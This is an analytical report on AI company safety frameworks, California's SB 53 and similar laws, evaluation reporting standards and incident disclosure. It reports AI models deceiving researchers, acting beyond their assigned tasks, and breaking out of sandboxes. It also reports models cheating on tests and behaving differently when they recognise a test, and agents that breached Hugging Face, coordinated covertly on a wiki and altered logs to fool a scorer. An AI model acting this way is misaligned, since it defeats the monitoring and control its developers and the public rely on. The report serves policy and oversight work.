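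These grades are for documents, so a company can score well even if it ignores its framework or sets its thresholds far too high, while a careful company that publishes little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Their method does catch weak wording that METR's count misses. xAI has a condition for halting deployment, but it provides only that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The firmer February 2025 draft committed xAI to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and it contained specific capability thresholds. In August xAI replaced the firm wording with "may" and removed those thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded one of them in cyber tests.

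### Promises to pause

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies. KQED reported the finding in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Anthropic made the clearest change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It explained that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The other three companies have put similar reasoning into their frameworks. OpenAI has its clause about rivals, and Google DeepMind says its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers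 adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework ties its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model already on the market could free Meta from the duty to stop.

The argument has some force, but if every company reasons this way, each can wait for the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that judging risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. A company that gives up an unconditional promise to pause could publish a conditional one instead, naming the rivals that would have to stop and the evidence it would accept. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that such a promise could help more than a general statement welcoming cooperation, if each company could quickly see whether the others had stopped.

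### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6.1 Astra

The first public test of SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own safety frameworks came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by omitting safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

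The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" for a model rated High in cybersecurity, with no further condition. The column that explains the danger describes a model that could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It called its own wording ambiguous and pointed out that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests or in the judgment of the Safety Advisory Group.

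OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability. The Midas Project argued that the company could not rule the ability out, because an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the disputed rule that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording of the requirement. OpenAI's reading fits the reason behind the rule, but the entry stating what the company had to do doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and published its justification, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it interpreted the rule in the safety report for the model in question, which gave up much of the benefit of having written the rule in advance. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an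 investigation.

Seven months later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

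This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product for safety, but weaker evidence that outsiders can predict when. The framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do. For deception, it gives no number and only suggests that OpenAI might justify a release by showing "sufficiently minimal indications" of it. SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to publish the results that led it to drop the model, because the law requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model.

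### Whether legal force makes promises vaguer

SB 53 lets a company write its own rules and then penalises it for breaking them, so a lawyer would naturally advise it to promise less. If OpenAI had plainly written that every High cyber model needed protection against misalignment, it could not have relied on ambiguity in February. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but they regard this as part of what a framework is for.

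A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its broader ones. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If the law applies only to the narrower document, a company can put its most ambitious promises in the broader one, where they are easier to drop.

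There is good reason to doubt, however, that the law is the main cause of vagueness. The frameworks with a median score of 18% date from before SB 53 took effect. xAI softened its text in August 2025, before California's governor had signed the bill, and Anthropic attributed the removal of its pause commitment to competition. The law's fines are also too small to explain much caution from the largest developers, though fear of bad publicity might.

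A company can break a purely voluntary promise, even a precise one, with few consequences. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed to sharing its test results. Under SB 53, a large developer that did this would have to defend itself to the attorney general, and one that deleted the commitment would have to publish its reasons. This makes it harder to abandon commitments quietly, though some companies may respond by committing to less from the start.

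The law probably encourages vagueness where it lets companies decide what their frameworks say. Legislators can counter this by giving companies a chance to correct honest mistakes. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would give a company 30 days to correct a violation, so it would have less to fear from making a specific promise. Legislators can also require specific content. The European Code already commits its signatories to risk tiers that can be measured. California could add a similar rule to SB 53, but state officials would then need enough expertise to tell a measurable threshold from one that only sounds precise.

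## Evaluation results: what a reader needs in order to check them

Most safety frameworks tie a company's precautions to its test results, so a misleading score can lead to the wrong precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model gave a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to work out what went wrong in laboratory procedures. The older o1 model had also scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. A reader who saw only the two equal scores might have concluded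 that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology.

### What to report with a score

An outsider can use a reported result only if the developer also discloses:

- the task, ideally with an example question, and how the testers graded the answers;
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active;
- how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, for instance with different prompts or extra training;
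- the tools and computing power the model could use;
- how well people do on the same test, and which people;
- the uncertainty, meaning a margin of error and the number of runs;
- what score would have changed the decision about the model.

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions about pathogens but refuses to give 50 of them. It scores 30%, but would score 80% for anyone who gets past the refusals. A model may also do much better on the same questions if it can search the web or reason for longer.

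A human baseline shows what a score means in practice. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so on that one the comparison flattered the model.)

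Companies are worst at disclosing what result would have changed their decisions. In a biology trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have reversed it.

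In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3. METR's best guess is just below a doubling, but much of its range is above, so a reader who saw only the best guess would think the question more settled than it is.

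### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned requirements like these into a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test is about, which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer |
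| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out the full ability |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margin of error, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
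| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have disproved it, a forecast, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its stated minimum, and none otherwise. For example, it gets half a point for giving a margin of error, and the full point if it also gives the number of runs and labels the figures clearly.

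The standard includes an example answer for each criterion. In one, an imaginary developer declares before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science students without specialist training, would be strong evidence that its model cannot give expert help in a laboratory. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it can, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding real work. In many tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is similarly stronger evidence than a high one, and a reader who doesn't know this may treat them as equally informative.

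STREAM grades how well a test is reported and leaves readers to judge how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for describing a useless test, but outsiders would then have the information to see that it was useless.

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, used it to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Each report included details that the others left out. A report that copied the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria.

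None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and no concrete conditions that would have disproved their conclusions. The Opus 4 report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested knowledge of simple facts or planning and reasoning.

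Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so the industry as a whole was probably worse. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the three they graded are now about a year and a half old.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results on 5,816 models from AI tests of every kind, including mathematics and coding. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how the testers prompted the model. Developers' reports were less complete than outsiders' reports on the same models and tests. For 98.2% of combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. An unconfirmed score with missing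 settings is therefore weak evidence, even if everyone involved is honest.

### The EU's model report

The safety chapter of the European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) makes much of this information compulsory for companies that sign it. For each model with systemic risk, they must give the AI Office a Model Report that contains:

- a description of the model, its versions, its training and its expected uses;
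- how the company intends the model to behave, which GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* breaks down into principles, their order of priority and topics the model should refuse;
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all relevant evaluation results, with the tasks, the scoring, the effort to draw out abilities, and comparisons with people where they make sense;
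- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and security measures;
- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or a justification for not using one.

The random samples are especially useful because the company cannot choose flattering ones. Someone who reads five transcripts can notice that a task was trivial or that the model misunderstood the instructions, which would not show up in an average score. The requirement that the company state when its reasons would stop holding is also close to the STREAM criterion on disproof, which all three reports failed to meet in 2025.

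The report is due before the model goes on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP, although the code allows a short delay if the company submits an interim version. The company must update the report if something undermines its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office receives all this in confidence, and the public gets at most a summary.

### A worked example: 3.1%, 3.3% and 39%

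Developers often test models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

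To interpret these percentages, a reader needs to know the number of scenarios, since 3.1% could mean one crossing in 32 scenarios or 31 in 1,000. With a crossing rate *p* and *n* scenarios, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If Anthropic ran 1,000 separate scenarios for each model, the margin for Mythos 5.2 would be 1.96 × √(0.031 × 0.969/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points.

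| Model | Crossings in an assumed 1,000 scenarios | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 31 | 3.1% | 2.0% to 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33 | 3.3% | 2.2% to 4.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 390 | 39% | 36.0% to 42.0% |

The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The true rate for Mythos 5.2 could be anywhere from 1.7 points lower than that of Opus 5.5 to 1.3 points higher, so these figures don't show that either model is safer. Anthropic would need around 60,000 scenarios for each model before a difference of 0.2 points exceeded its margin of error.

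The improvement over Mythos 5 is 35.9 points, give or take about 3. Even with only 100 scenarios per model, the range for Mythos 5 would start at about 29%, well above the roughly 9% where the ranges for the two newer models would end.

If Mythos 5.2 had instead crossed the limits once in 32 scenarios, the simple formula would fail because its range would include rates below zero. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts, gives a range of about 0.6% to 16%, so a company would be wrong to report 3.1% without qualification.

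The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the 1,000 scenarios were ten minor variations on each of 100 situations, the model might behave the same way in all ten, and the real margin of error could be as large as for 100 scenarios. A developer can help readers check for this by publishing the result for each scenario. Readers could then also compare two models scenario by scenario, which can usually detect smaller differences than comparing their averages.

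Some published results already include the count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. That is 21%, with a Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%, so a reader can tell that the behaviour was common in that test, but not exactly how common.

### Whether the model knew it was a test

A precise crossing rate still measures only how a model behaves in tests. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can change what it does. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

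The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and a model that considers that it might be in a test may not believe it. But if, for illustration, the 96% also applied to the 1,000 sandbox scenarios, the model would have considered the possibility in all but 40 of them. All 31 crossings could have happened in those 40, a rate of 78%, or none of them could have. Even with no crossings in the 40, a true rate of up to about 7% would be plausible. The overall 3.1% therefore doesn't show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, which matters most for its use outside tests. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the crossing rates with and without signs of suspicion.

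To measure how often evaluation awareness matters, Anthropic has an automated investigator examine the model's internal computations in each transcript of a behavioural audit, and has another model judge whether awareness shaped a substantive choice. The second model judged that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. However, cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

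A model that thinks its developer is watching may behave unusually well, while one that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking in a test were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

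Good behaviour in a test deserves less trust, because a model with bad aims would have a reason to hide them from its testers. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but it could therefore have more than one cause. In a related investigation, newer models showed a similar improvement over Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether better training or evaluation awareness explains that improvement.

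Testers can alter a model's internal computations to suppress its recognition of a test, then run the test again. If the model behaves much worse, its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Anthropic used this method, called steering, on Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals for the same purpose, and that without it they may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control.

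Models can also distort results by cheating. *The purchasable half*, by scenarica, recounts that UK AISI ran five models 475 times each and found that all five cheated. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Knowing the number of runs, a reader can work out that the first two rates are statistically indistinguishable and that GPT-5.4 cheated more often than Mythos Preview. UK AISI calls these rates lower-bound estimates because its monitor may have missed some attempts. A developer that doesn't check for cheating may report a high score that overstates what its model can do without it.

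### Risk reports and safety cases

To judge how dangerous a model is, somebody has to combine even well-reported results with evidence about safeguards, security and the company's conduct. A developer can do this in a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, or in a risk report, which is an account of the evidence on how dangerous its models and practices are, including the weaknesses.

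Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for risk reports in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A risk report would cover incidents, broken commitments, staff views on the risks, and dangers the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would contain all the significant information a reader needs to estimate the risk, but would not have to state a conclusion.

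Greenblatt's main worry about safety cases is that researchers told to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so, especially if they expect the company to release it anyway. He does not expect companies to produce sound safety cases for the risks he fears most, so readers would learn more from the underlying evidence. Experts also disagree deeply about those risks, and someone who rejects a safety case's assumptions can still use the evidence.

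The argument for safety cases is that the developer of a dangerous technology should have to show that the technology is safe enough, and should stop if it can't. Evidence on AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it. A risk report might therefore lead readers to conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. If the same facts were presented as a failed safety case, readers would see that the company could not demonstrate safety, and that sounds like a reason to pause.

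Greenblatt accepts that the burden of proof belongs to developers, but he predicts that in practice they would write bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws would rarely stop anyone. He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report, where reviewers could criticise it, and would have the company announce when it could no longer make a convincing one.

One reader of Greenblatt's essay replied that safety cases become far more valuable if someone evaluates them and can restrict a company's work when they fail. The EU's AI Office has such powers, so it makes sense for the EU to require developers to explain why a risk is acceptable. The American state laws do not require a regulator's approval before release. Where no one can restrict a company's work, a failed safety case may change nothing, and a frank account of the evidence is more useful to everyone else than a safety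 case.

### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has tried a mixture of the two. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for later obligations under its own safety policy. The report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Reviews by other Anthropic staff and by METR accompanied the report.

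By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) ran to 186 pages and covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is structured as a safety case with eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can justify a confident conclusion if they are independent, but they support it much less if they share a weakness, such as the model recognising when it is being tested. The numbered structure makes it easy for a reader to question whether the four claims justify the third, and the report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

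Other parts are closer to what Greenblatt wanted. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists sections on the company's own lapses, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. An author writing only to argue for safety would have had little reason to include them. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for conceding serious objections without changing its conclusions.

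METR's reviews show what an informed outsider can add. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR published its own opinion:

| Date of review | Subject | What METR reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report | Whether the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low |
| 12 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage |
| 8 May 2026 | February 2026 Risk Report | The section on automated research |
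| 20 October 2026 | August 2026 Risk Report | The section on misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | August 2026 Risk Report | The section on automated research |

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research.

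METR showed that readers should not accept the company's conclusion on the evidence given, but it did not show that the risk was high. Most readers could not have shown even the first point, because they lacked the unpublished material. The review also had some influence, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and issued a second version of its review to cover the changes.

METR went further and wrote a report itself, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This comes closer to Greenblatt's ideal, in which independent outsiders write the report as well as review it. However, few organisations have the expertise to do this, and the companies took part voluntarily.

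### Hazards of publishing results

When test questions leak into training data, the harm depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology test looks more dangerous than it is, and the company may take unnecessary precautions. Leaked tests of behaviour are worse because they can make a model look safer than it is, so a developer should guard its behavioural scenarios more closely than its knowledge questions. It can still publish one example without revealing much of a test. A single question from the 33-question weapons test in the Opus 4 report would have exposed only 3% of it. Testers can also write new questions regularly and compare the scores on old and new ones. If the new questions are equally hard but a model does much better on the old ones, it has probably seen the old ones before.

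People who want to misuse AI can also use published results to find which model scores highest on virology. Companies already promote their models' scientific skill, so hiding the safety score would conceal less than it seems to. Details are more dangerous, such as a breakdown of which steps of an attack a model handles best. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold such details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms the relevant facts in the published report. They also show how to redact an example by removing the pathogen's name and the steps of the procedure but keeping the form and length of the answer, so an expert can still judge how hard the question was.

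Honest reporting can make the companies that test most thoroughly look worse, even when all of them run the same test. Suppose one developer spends three months drawing out its model's abilities and reports a score of 45%, while a rival with an equally capable model stops after a week and reports 30%. The first developer looks more dangerous because it was more careful. Companies that allow outside review can also receive more public criticism. All five reviews of company risk reports in METR's *Updates* are about Anthropic, because it publishes such reports and lets METR examine them, so the unfavourable findings in those reviews are only about Anthropic.

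Readers can correct for part of this if every developer states how much effort its testers made, as STREAM recommends. They could then treat a score of 30% after a week's work as a lower bound. Regulators could go further and set a minimum effort, so that no company gained by stopping early. It would help even more if one outside body ran the same tests on every company's models. When UK AISI measured cheating in five models, it did the same number of runs for each, so no developer looked worse merely because its own staff had searched more carefully.

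## Reporting incidents and near misses

System cards mostly cover planned tests. An incident is an unplanned event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, perhaps because somebody noticed in time. Dangerous behaviour that stays inside a test is a test result. For example, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox to see whether Mythos 5.2 would reach outside it. But a test becomes an incident if the model affects something the testers did not mean to include.

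Incidents show what models do in situations that nobody thought to test. Reporting near misses matters most for catastrophic risk, because if the law requires reports only after mass harm, the first report will come too late.

### What each law counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

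- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round that company's "controls or monitoring", outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

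The first three items require actual harm. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and an event must meet every part of it. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments narrowed the bill by adding the condition of death or bodily injury to the items on weights and loss of control. So if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state unless someone was killed or injured.

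The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". These are events that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. This definition also requires harm, but its threshold is far lower.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
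|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "within 15 days of discovering" the incident; 24 hours if it "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
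| EU AI Act | "without undue delay" | AI Office |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour reporting limit a marked departure from California's. As summarised in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois wording also makes it harder for a developer to delay a report until it has finished investigating. Lawyers' summaries leave some doubt about when the Illinois duty begins. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 for the act as a whole, while Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reporting among the duties that start a year later.

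The European Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into fixed deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The public sees little of what companies report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office will publish annual reports from 2028, according to the reference article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In the EU, officials must keep companies' confidential information secret, but Arnold and Llerena note that the AI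 Act lets them share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

Even the officials may learn very little. A developer could fit the Californian report into a paragraph, since it has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York act lists the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Members of the public can also file reports, through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports and not those from the public.

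### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the models to attack an outside company. The facts came out over about three months:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
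- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were behind the breach. It had made the connection the day before.
- **28 July:** OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a detailed technical account, which Willison described as a crash course in modern adversarial security.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own, after an investigation at OpenAI's invitation and within agreed limits.
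- **4 September:** Reuters revealed an earlier event that OpenAI had not announced.
- **14 October:** Euronews reported that the EU's AI Office had demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face within about a day of discovering it, sooner than most of the legal deadlines would have required, but it was slow to discover its role. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

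OpenAI had near misses before the attack. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team responded. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board the agents had improvised, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

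A duty to report near misses within 15 days would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator about the May events by the middle of June, about a month before the breach. The regulator probably would not have understood them, since OpenAI's own security leaders did not have all the information. The duty might have done more good inside the company. Staff would have had to write down what the team had seen and decide how serious it was, and the people who handled the July outage could have read that record.

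### The event that OpenAI did not announce

In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers. Since May the agents had used it as a message board to exchange ways of cheating on their tasks and avoiding OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation. It also said the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

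Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI also said in its defence that the event resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such events. The industry does lack a standard, but two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them says OpenAI refused to answer.

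The wiki case was a near miss that no journalist would have noticed without outside help. The damage was small, mostly a nuisance for the site's moderator. But agents that were supposed to work alone had cooperated on the open internet for weeks, and the same behavior made the July attack possible.

### Whether any law required a report

Of the four laws, only SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were in force in July. The table applies the later state laws as if they were in force then too.

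| Legal test | Law | Facts of the Hugging Face case | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with weights that causes death or injury | California, New York, Illinois | Nobody was physically hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | California, New York, Illinois | No mass injury, and damage far below $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | California, New York, Illinois | The models escaped their limits, but nobody was physically hurt | No |
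| Deception that defeats the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | California, New York, Illinois | Agents tampered with records of their actions; the effect on catastrophic risk is open to dispute | Arguable |
| Serious incident | EU | The models broke into an outside company and obtained some private data | Probably, though lawyers disagree |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said the case "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law is not meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

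The fourth kind of incident excludes some evaluations, and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the sort OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. It covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that defeats the developer's controls, and OpenAI's test was about hacking.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had. Forlini reports that the agents altered transcripts and tried hard to tamper with logs of their own actions, mainly so that the test's automated scorer would count their solutions as legitimate. That looks like deception against the developer's monitoring, although OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring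 program rather than its monitoring.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list of catastrophic dangers. But the law also requires the event to show a materially higher risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach too remote from harm on that scale. But OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it awkward to argue that the event showed little about risk.

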